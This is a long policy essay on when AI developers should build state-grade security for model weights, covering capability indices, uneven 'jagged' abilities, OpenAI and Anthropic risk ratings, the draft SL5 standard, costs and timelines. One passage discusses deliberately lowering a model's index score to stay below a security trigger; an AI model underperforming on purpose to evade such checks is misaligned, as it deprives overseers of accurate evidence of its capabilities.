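Replacing an index's tests can change scores substantially. On September 1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, the highest result Artificial Analysis had recorded. Three days later the firm removed a science test that models had saturated and added harder ones, and it soon made further changes. By September 9 Fable 5.1's score was 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A rule with a trigger at 60 would have covered Fable 5.1 on September 1 and stopped covering it by September 9, although its weights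 had not changed.

A law that named one version of the index would have the same weakness as one that fixed METR's set of tasks. Linked scales handle this problem better. The Epoch index gives harder tests a higher difficulty rating, so a lower percentage on a harder test doesn't necessarily lower a model's index score. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

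Even on a linked scale, scores shift a little because Epoch AI re-estimates every value when new results arrive. A model at 159.8 could cross a trigger set at 160 without anyone retesting it. A rule could deal with this by making security requirements permanent once a model crosses the trigger.

### Leaked questions and deliberate failure

A model may score well because its training data included the test questions, or because its developer trained it on very similar ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate its scores, and sees some evidence that it is more common among developers of open-weight models. Epoch also uses some results that developers report themselves, and they may have selected those that make their models look good. To limit that bias, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

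Artificial Analysis increasingly relies on tests whose questions or answers are private. These made up 20% of the index before its revision in early September, and 60% in version 5. Private tests are harder to train on, but a developer also can't fully inspect them if it disputes its score. If a score could oblige a company to build SL4 security, the company would want a way to appeal, perhaps to an auditor with access to the questions.

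Scoring low on purpose is harder on an index than on a single test. To lower its score substantially, a company would have to make its model worse at many different tasks, which customers and evaluators might notice. But a company just above the threshold would need to lose only a point or two. Inflated scores are less dangerous for security than artificially low ones, since they lead to protection that is too early or too strong.

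### Effort, tools and safeguards

The same weights can have very different scores depending on how much a user spends. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where it reasons for longer and costs $10.04 per task instead of $0.98. A trigger at 50 would apply at the highest setting but not at the lowest. Scores also depend on tools, and the current index lets models run code while they solve the physics problems.

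Tests for weight security should use the highest setting and the best tools, because a state with enough chips can use them. The result is only a lower limit on what a thief could achieve, since better tools or further training might make the model more capable after the theft. A developer would therefore need to repeat the tests for as long as it kept the weights.

Safeguards also lower the scores of public models. When Claude Fable 5 flagged a request as dangerous, evaluators could either count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis's evaluation fell back to the older model on about 8% of tasks. A thief could remove those safeguards and use the stronger model for every task. The same article notes that outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to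 the public.

An index meant to trigger state-grade security would therefore have to use results from models tested before release and without their safeguards. Only the developer, or an evaluator working inside the company, could run those tests. The evaluator would also need good security, since spies would want access to a model without safeguards.

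## The objection that uneven abilities make general triggers too vague

An index score is an average, so two models with the same score may have very different strengths and may attract different thieves. Critics can therefore object that a general trigger, whether it uses compute, task length or an index, is too vague to guide the protection of a model's weights.

### The jagged frontier

A model has a jagged capability profile if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem no harder. Researchers noticed this kind of unevenness long before language models. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while basic perception, which people find easy, took much more.

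The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment that academics and researchers from the consulting firm BCG ran with consultants. Ethan Mollick, one of the academics, recalls in *The Shape of AI* that the team called AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that did not match how hard the work seemed to people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from the study that how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A security planner therefore can't assume that a model that has passed a very hard test can also do a job that looks easier.

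Helen Toner's 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, on what AI's uneven abilities mean for policy, gave several examples of them. The best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. In 2025, a model running a small shop did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up their price.

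Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks such unevenness may last. Training is easy in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked automatically, which does not work for a business strategy. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but much of the information a university's finance officer relies on is in outdated documents and colleagues' memories. Scientists use AI among people who want it to succeed, while an army has to expect an enemy to try to mislead its AI. Some work also has to be done by hand or in person.

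Toner tentatively concludes that policymakers should think less about where AI will end up and more about which abilities will arrive first and how far apart they will arrive. People may also work alongside AI for a long time, covering for its weaknesses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no capability threshold has special significance, so a company's announcement that it had built artificial general intelligence would not be "an actionable event". In their view, AI's effects depend largely on how organisations adopt it, which a test of the model alone can't measure. But they expect AI with uneven abilities to transform society long before it matches people at everything, which is a reason not to wait for a very high general score.

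These writers do not discuss when to protect model weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their discussion. Morris and colleagues come closest, since they apply jaggedness to companies' safety frameworks. The objection to general security triggers extends these writers' observations to weight security.

### From uneven abilities to a vague trigger

The argument has three premises:

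1. Engineers design security measures to stop particular attackers from causing particular harms.
2. Models with very different capability profiles can have the same general reading.
3. Models with different profiles attract different attackers and make different harms possible.

If all three are true, an engineer who knows only the general reading does not know what to build.

Suppose a generalist model and a specialist model both average 60% on tests in ten domains. The generalist scores 60% in every domain. The specialist scores 100% in six (programming, hacking, biology, chemistry, physics and engineering) and 0% in the other four (law, finance, logistics and management).

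Suppose each score is the chance of completing one stage of a project, and the stages are independent. The two models would then be useful for very different projects.

| Project | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a factory (programming, hacking, engineering) | 22% | 100% |
| Run a supply business (finance, logistics, management) | 22% | 0% |
| Sell new software (programming, law, finance) | 22% | 0% |

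An intelligence service that wanted to sabotage factories might mount a top-priority operation to steal the specialist, and a criminal gang might want it for extortion. The generalist would suit a government or company that wanted cheap help with many kinds of office work and had staff to correct its mistakes. A developer might reasonably choose SL5 for the specialist and a lower security level for the generalist, but it could not use the average to tell the two apart.

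The problem extends beyond these two models. There are 210 ways to choose the six domains in which a specialist scores 100%, and all of them give an average of 60%. Hacking is among the six in 126 of these cases and absent from the other 84.

The example is exaggerated, because real abilities tend to rise together. A model that is excellent at programming is usually good at mathematics too, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation to give each model a single level of ability. Most of the 210 specialists are therefore unlikely to exist. A state could also use its own lawyers and logistics officers where the specialist fails, as Toner's point about people covering for AI suggests. Gaps in a model's abilities would therefore hinder a well-staffed thief less than a small gang.

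### Measuring the unevenness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring jaggedness directly. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. A result of +2 means the model is two standard deviations above the human average. They limit results to a range such as −3 to +3 so that one extreme value can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks, so it is zero for a model that gets the same result on every task, whether above or below the human average.

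They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3% of human contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. Its successor improved at both, but more at visual reasoning, so its abilities were more even. Two tests are far too few to show whether the abilities of models in general are becoming more even.

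Morris and colleagues also recommend tracking a model's "floor", the minimum level it reaches across all skills. They think a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely, because a complex attack requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together. They suggest that models with uneven abilities tend to complement workers, while models with more even abilities may replace them suddenly once AI becomes cheaper than labour. A regulator interested in near-general capability could require both a high average and a high floor. In the example, the generalist has a floor of 60% and the specialist has a floor of zero.

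These extra numbers would distinguish the generalist from the specialists, but not the specialists from one another, because all 210 have the same average, floor and spread of scores. A regulator would know that a model's abilities were extremely uneven, but not whether it could hack. The limit of three standard deviations also hides how far a model exceeds human ability, which may be what a foreign state wants to know. The full profile is therefore more useful to a security planner than any summary of it.

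### OpenAI's uneven ratings

OpenAI already publishes a simple profile of its leading models, with separate ratings for three kinds of danger. The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the September ratings from its card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Models | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
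| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | High | High | Below High |

Astra's uneven abilities support the objection. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. But it rated the model below High for self-improvement. Astra still solved 78% of a set of debugging problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. A trigger based only on automated research would have missed a model that many intelligence services would want.

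Separate ratings can also be too coarse. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship model and Luna the cheapest and fastest of that generation. Both have the same three ratings, though a thief would presumably prefer Sol.

Astra's abilities are uneven within each domain, too. On one set of cyber challenges from Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, Astra had an average success rate of 100% at simulated network attacks but only 52% at evading detection. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But in OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The two companies used different methods, and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, but a developer relying on only one of these tests could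 have reached a very different view of the model depending on which test it used.

The biology results are similarly mixed. Astra exceeded OpenAI's guideline scores on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy, but as a precaution it treated the model as High. Astra scored zero on a test of predicting which proteins would bind, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%.

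OpenAI introduced encryption and access controls for Astra. It also describes limits on outgoing data, tools for detecting weight theft and stronger network isolation for higher-risk research. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are rated only High in cybersecurity, received the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models.

Astra's safeguards also show a weakness in the objection. OpenAI adapts its protections against misuse to the domain, with different rules for dangerous biology and dangerous hacking, and separate programmes for trusted users in each field. But it describes one set of security controls for the weights. Encryption and a cap on outgoing data protect the weights whatever the model can do. The premise that engineers design measures against particular harms is therefore largely true of filters and refusals, but much less true of weight security, which depends mainly on who will try to steal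 the weights.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic has also moved away from general ratings. Under its first policy, from 2023, an "AI Safety Level" could describe a whole model as well as a set of safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

Specific capabilities have also been hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

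Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

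Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can accept the burden of a doubtful threshold more easily than it can persuade a competitor to accept it.

At the same time, Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for future models. Its earlier policies had used such lists to define some safety levels and left the higher ones largely undefined, because the company could not yet know what they would require. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the lists "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. It says developers should instead make a convincing argument that their systems are safe, one that covers particular kinds of attacker.

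This experience supports part of the objection, because Anthropic found that it could not write a useful list of controls years in advance. But the threshold concerned a single domain, so uneven abilities across domains were not the main cause of the ambiguity. Replacing general triggers with specific ones would not remove the ambiguity.

### Several triggers joined by "any of"

Defenders of triggers can accept that models with different abilities may get the same score, and use several measures instead of one. A rule could require SL4 for any model that reached a threshold for advanced hacking, new biological weapons, automated AI research or general capability. Each threshold could also have its own security level. The AI companies already have separate thresholds for different dangers, so the idea is practical.

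In the example, a 90% threshold for hacking would apply to the specialist but not to the generalist. If the generalist's broad usefulness also justified SL4, the rule would need a general threshold too, perhaps an average of 50%. Specific triggers therefore supplement a general trigger but don't fully replace it. A list of particular dangers can also miss value that comes from many ordinary uses, or from an ability that nobody thought to test.

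Adding triggers also adds false alarms. If each of four tests had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. A regulator could require stronger evidence for each threshold, but would then miss more models that need protection.

The reply is still a good one because it addresses the most obvious fault of a single average. A regulator that used it would at least know which ability had set off the trigger, and could use that to judge who might want the model. Ambiguity remains within each domain, as in Anthropic's biology tests and the conflicting results for Astra.

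### Automated research as an exception

Another reply is that models with different ability profiles may not attract different attackers. A thief could use a model that automates AI research to build a successor without the original's weaknesses, so the stolen model's profile would matter less.

Toner calls this a typical argument for expecting jaggedness to disappear, and accepts that it may be right. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such research would speed up progress without limit, want early warning of AI systems that improve themselves. They point out that a model could meet a common definition of general intelligence while still being far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without meeting that definition. This is a reason to test research ability separately from general ability.

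But Toner's explanations for uneven AI abilities give reasons to doubt that automated researchers could quickly remove every weakness. No experiment in a data centre can show within a week whether a business strategy will work over five years. A thief might therefore be able to improve a stolen model quickly at programming but much more slowly at logistics or management.

AI research also involves many kinds of tasks, and a model may be good at some and bad at others. Morris and colleagues note that engineering work slows much of this research, so a model that writes excellent code could speed it up without having good research ideas. A developer would have to decide how much of the research a model must automate before its other weaknesses no longer matter.

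The reply works best for a model that can do nearly all of the research. An engineer has good reason to prepare to defend such a model against the strongest states, whatever its other abilities. The reply does not help with models like Astra, which may be worth stealing before they can automate research.

### Acting on a vague threshold

A developer can also accept all three premises and still act on a general trigger. It may not know exactly what a model can do, but protecting the weights too late could be far worse than protecting them too early.

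Suppose SL4 costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of theft from 40% to 10%. If the theft of a valuable model would cause $20 billion of losses, SL4 prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × $20 billion = $6 billion for such a model. SL4 is therefore worth building if the chance that the model is that valuable is more than one in six. A developer whose tests left it only 30% sure that its model was that valuable should still build SL4.

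Developers have acted on this kind of evidence. OpenAI was still testing Astra when it announced stricter security for the model, one day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Anthropic took similar precautions in biology and judged the burden reasonable.

The same calculation gives a less clear answer for SL5. Suppose SL5 costs another $3 billion and reduces the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. With $20 billion at stake, it prevents an expected loss of only $1.6 billion, so it isn't worth buying even if the developer is certain that the model is valuable. With $100 billion at stake, it prevents an expected loss of $8 billion, so it is worth buying if the developer is at least 38% sure that the model is valuable.

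The choice between SL4 and SL5 therefore depends on how much a thief could gain, which depends on the model's profile. A vague reading of that profile may justify starting on SL4 but not SL5. Money may not be the only obstacle to SL5. Anthropic points out that RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

A regulator also has a harder task than a company that acts on its own doubts. If a 30% chance is enough to require SL4, the regulator needs a fair way to estimate that chance for every developer. Otherwise a company that admitted its uncertainty would have to pay for SL4, while a more confident company with the same test results would not.

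### Naming the attacker

The last reply is that engineers don't need to know what an attacker would use the model for. A rule can specify the attacker that security must stop and leave the choice of controls to the developer. RAND's levels already work this way when companies use them as goals. An engineer told to stop routine operations by leading state services can start work without knowing whether those services want the model for hacking or logistics.

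A clear description of the attacker can also make a capability threshold less vague. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic applied its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to models that could significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) more exactly describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it enables that team to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. As a baseline, evaluators can imagine the same team with only the best AI models of 2023.

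The likely thief of a broadly useful model is a state, so a general trigger already partly determines which attacker to defend against. A high score on a general measure can therefore indicate a need for SL4 or SL5 even if nobody knows the model's exact strengths and weaknesses. This makes the objection much weaker for weight security than for other safeguards.

But a state might mount a routine operation against one model and a top-priority one against another with the same average. The specialist in the example might attract the stronger operation for its hacking ability alone. To choose between SL4 and SL5, a developer would still have to examine the model's strongest abilities and compare them with what rival states already have.

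Open-ended requirements also leave room for disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good safety argument. Without the third-party oversight that Anthropic favours, two companies could set out to stop the same attacker and build very different defences.

A developer also has to choose some security controls before it knows what a model can do, because it has to start on the slowest ones long before the model exists. At that stage, it has only a forecast of the model's general ability and can't be sure in which areas the model will be strongest.

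## The case for building state-grade security before any trigger

If the slowest controls have to be in place before the model, a developer could start on them now, without waiting for any proxy to reach a threshold. Several security specialists recommend this for SL5, which requires special buildings, new kinds of chips and vetted staff. These take years to obtain, while models improve within months. If a developer starts building only when a model is valuable enough to attract a top-priority operation, the weights will be exposed throughout construction.

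*AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critique of the companies' safety policies, draws on conversations with security specialists. It concludes that preparing for SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It recommends "optionality", meaning finishing the slow work in advance so a company can implement SL5 quickly when it needs to.

Building early also weakens a company's incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic had a reason to avoid doing so under its earlier policy, because crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause. A company that has already paid for the protections loses less by admitting that a model needs them.

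The need for state-grade security may also come from a danger that no trigger covers. Hacking is not one of the threats in Anthropic's scaling policy. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, hacking was the main reason for the changes in the company's report, including those to its appendix on weight security.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for early work is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, whose first version dates from March 2026. The SL5 Task Force behind it includes about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

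The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. It keeps the catalogue's controls and adds instructions for SL5. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which actions. The overlay applies this control to work with protected weights and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to have the company's highest internal clearance.

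The draft adapts 43 controls in ten families and concentrates on work that developers must plan years ahead. SL5 also needs ordinary controls, most of which the draft leaves to later versions.

| Slow item | What the draft requires | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms that meet US standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence | Builders should put the radio shielding and power filtering into the structure from the start |
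| Chips | AI chips that encrypt the links between them, keep the host computer out of their memory and run only signed code | Chip designers must include these features before manufacturing begins |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and at least two people with the highest clearance in protected areas | Companies must set up a vetting programme, and may need government help or new laws |

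The most valuable weights stay in "weight enclaves", sections of a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and staff must carry larger transfers between facilities on encrypted storage devices. The equipment racks inside must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that spies can't reconstruct data from the signals.

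Chips may be the hardest item to speed up. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and check code, and their security design does not cover physical attacks. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

The draft sets no trigger of its own, because each developer sets the capability thresholds for its "covered models". The standard is intended mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, but a company could choose a different threshold, or one so high that none of its models qualified. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would also certify the buildings, and the draft questions whether this provides meaningful assurance. A developer can therefore start construction under the standard without a trigger, but someone still has to decide which models to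 keep in the buildings.

### How far the companies have got

*Lock Down the Labs*, an early warning from *Situational Awareness*, described protecting AI secrets from states as "an immense effort" that the companies were not on track to make. Informal estimates from 2024 to 2026 show slow progress. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3, and a few might be starting on SL4.

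By the spring of 2026 the leading companies were broadly at SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic also had some SL4 measures. It allowed only approved programs to run and limited outgoing data, but it enforced that limit through the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it through hardware.

If the typical company moved from 2.5 to 3 in a little over two years, two more levels at that pace would take more than eight years. The estimates are too rough for a forecast. OpenAI tightened its security again in August 2026, but the higher levels are harder to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before any developer has SL5.

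Outsiders cannot easily check how secure an AI company is. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* publishes security goals but redacts parts of them, partly to avoid helping attackers.

Some lapses have become public anyway. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company launched a restricted programme for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as a breach of access to the model, which is less serious than the theft of its weights. Still, misuse of legitimate access is one of the problems SL3 is supposed to address.

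### What a company can't do alone

RAND thought companies would need new equipment and help from the national security community to reach SL5. It recommended developing a sealed device, similar to those banks use for encryption keys, that would let a company run a model for customers while keeping the weights locked away.

SL4 looks more achievable than SL5. Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires coordination across the industry and with government. RAND suggests that a company that has to climb several levels within a few years identify the higher-level measures that can't be rushed and start on them alongside the easier ones.

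Government matters for vetting because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a state can. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. But government clearances may be too slow for AI companies, and many of their technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want new procedures that would let trustworthy foreign staff keep working on the most advanced models.

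Nevo's proposal for a national effort, published by the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years:

1. Government departments would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, and whether they could convert existing buildings.
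2. The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch.
3. The government and companies would build full-scale SL5 data centres together, for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, as it owns the Energy Department's national laboratories.

An important weakness of triggers is that a developer might discover only after training that a model was critical to secure. The pilots would help, because the developer could move the model into one as an emergency measure. In the meantime the pilots could run sensitive work for government clients, so they would be useful even if no such model appeared.

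Official standards are at an earlier stage. The agenda for a NIST workshop in July listed talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST has since published a first draft of its own guidance on AI data-centre security, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A law that required SL5 today would have no finished standard to refer to.

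### How early a trigger would have to be

Time horizons can be used to compare how long state-grade security takes to build with how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a model becomes worth a top-priority operation to steal when it can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about a year at 105 days per doubling, which is close to METR's recent estimates, or two years at seven months per doubling, which is closer to the older trend.

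SL5 takes at least as long. The draft standard doesn't give separate lead times for buildings, chips and staff, but its target date is 22 to 45 months after publication. The IFP proposal allows two to three years. Ladish cited a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research could take up to five years.

To find the latest safe trigger, divide 167 hours by two for every doubling that fits into the lead time.

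| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 105 days | Trigger if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 50 hours | 92 hours |
| Two years | 1.3 hours | 16 hours |
| Three years | 7 minutes | 4.7 hours |

With a two-year lead time, the trigger has to be about 1/124 of the danger line at the faster rate and 1/11 at the slower one. With three years, the faster rate requires a trigger of seven minutes, which would cover models that no intelligence service would bother to steal. The leading models had passed all the two-year and three-year values by spring 2026. If a working month is the right danger line, building SL5 should already have begun.

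In December 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours, 2.1 doublings short of a working month. They would reach a working month around June 2027 at the faster rate and January 2028 at the slower one. A developer that started a two-year project in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, 18 months late in the first case and 11 in the second. The British government's estimate favours the faster rate. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the government found that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months.

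But the danger line is a guess, and tests may overstate what models can do on real work. If a model needs a test horizon 30 times longer to complete a real month-long project, it needs another 4.9 doublings. That moves the danger date to about November 2028 at the faster rate and November 2030 at the slower one. The same two-year project would then finish roughly on time at the faster rate and almost two years early at the slower one. If a developer waits to find out which case is true, it will lose the time it needs for construction.

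### What early construction could cost

Security at this level makes research harder. Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because staff would have to test and sign every program first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since each enclave has to stay in one facility. Thiergart warns that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce the companies' productivity too much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the data rates in AI systems, and that isolating machines after a break-in wastes expensive computing time.

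Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. Slower research could hurt the company more than the expense. Suppose SL5 slows a company's progress by a fifth, and its competitors' effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the company operates at SL5 for two years before it needs to, its effective compute falls behind theirs by a factor of about 2.4.

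Most of this cost comes from working under SL5 rather than building it. Nevo argues that having the option to use SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. This is largely right, because researchers can work as normal until the company switches SL5 on. Building it would still take money and the time of scarce security engineers, who could otherwise fix the weaknesses that ordinary criminals exploit.

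Small developers could not afford SL5. A rule could exempt them, as in the regulatory framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. That framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. RAND similarly includes proportionality among its principles for enforcing AI security standards. An exempt company might still train an unusually valuable model, but it could rent space in a shared facility like the pilots in the IFP proposal.

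### Can anyone stop a top-priority operation?

Early spending makes little sense if SL5 cannot work, and some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some past thefts support this view. Ladish recalls that China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by attacking the less secure companies in its supply chain. AI companies have long supply chains too. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. In both cases, the owners had strong reasons to protect what was stolen.

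Serving customers makes the weights even harder to protect, because a company with millions of customers keeps copies in many internet-connected data centres. The draft standard covers only training and internal use, and Thiergart has asked whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all.

This limits what SL5 can do for models with broad economic value. A company can keep a model in an isolated network and still get most of the benefit if its main use is to speed up AI research, but isolation would remove much of the value of a model that helps millions of people in ordinary jobs. The current SL5 plans therefore fit a trigger based on automated research much better than one based on general capability. MATS, a research training programme, describes the SL5 group's goal more narrowly as protecting the companies' "core internal operations", and reports that the group is building mock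 SL5 data centres with the companies.

Imperfect protection can still be worth having. RAND's highest attacker class covers only the few operations that the strongest states prioritise, so security that only such an operation could breach still stops those states' many routine ones. Delaying a theft also helps, because if better defences hold a thief off for a year while the owner's effective compute grows ninefold, the stolen model will be well behind the owner's newest one.

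### One trigger to build and another to operate

Valuable models may also arrive late, or prove less useful to states than expected. A staged trigger would limit the developer's losses in either case. At the early trigger, the developer would start the slow work, such as site design, agreements with chip makers and the vetting programme. At the later one, it would move the weights into the enclaves and start enforcing the strict working rules.

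Suppose the first stage costs $1 billion, the second costs $4 billion, and the second has a 50% chance of being needed. Building everything at once costs $5 billion, while building in stages costs an average of $3 billion ($1 billion plus half of $4 billion). The saving is only real if the second stage is quick, so the Task Force's goal of activation within six months is essential to the plan. If chips or buildings had to wait for the second trigger, the developer would again face a lead time of two years or more.

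The first stage should also favour work that AI will not make much faster. According to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, AI is likely to greatly speed up some kinds of security work before SL5 becomes necessary. Rewriting insecure software is a plausible example, since models are already good programmers. They can do less to speed up the construction of a shielded building or shorten the years between a chip's design and its delivery.

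Training compute suits the early trigger because a developer knows it before training starts, and a mistake wastes only the work of the first stage. But the leading companies have already passed any sensible early trigger, so they have no reason to wait for one. It would mainly help newer companies decide when to begin.

The later trigger needs better evidence, since acting on it slows research and may cut off customers. If activating SL5 takes six months, this trigger falls at a task horizon of 50 to 92 hours in the table. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach 50 hours within about five weeks at the faster rate, and 92 hours in about eight months at the slower one. Nobody could finish an SL5 data centre by either date.

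Until then, developers will have to rely on weaker protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models that are riskier than the company's best public model, for example because they lack safeguards, and securing them against at least routine state operations. That amounts to SL4 for the models whose theft would do the most damage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, similarly recommends that official standards start with current best practice and add stricter requirements in phases.

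A company's promise to build defences is also easier to check than a promise to be secure. An inspector can confirm that the company has bought a site, signed a contract for chips with the required features and hired staff to run background checks, without learning how the defences work. Governments could require those steps now and choose the later trigger once they know more about what the models can do.

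## Whether developers can tell that AI research has been automated

Automated AI research is the obvious candidate for the later trigger, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already link it to strict security. But a developer must be able to tell when its models have reached the threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic released a good deal of it in 2026, and METR examined some of this from inside the company.

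### Tests against human researchers

A developer can give people and models the same research problems and compare the results. METR did this in RE-Bench, published in November 2024, which set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

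Newer models have overtaken people on some problems of this kind. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same piece of code, which a skilled person can make about four times as fast in four to eight hours. According to Winsome Marketing, Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another experiment, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week.

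A program can score both of these tasks, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try. So Anthropic also took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Good single steps do not guarantee a good project, because an early mistake can waste weeks of later work.

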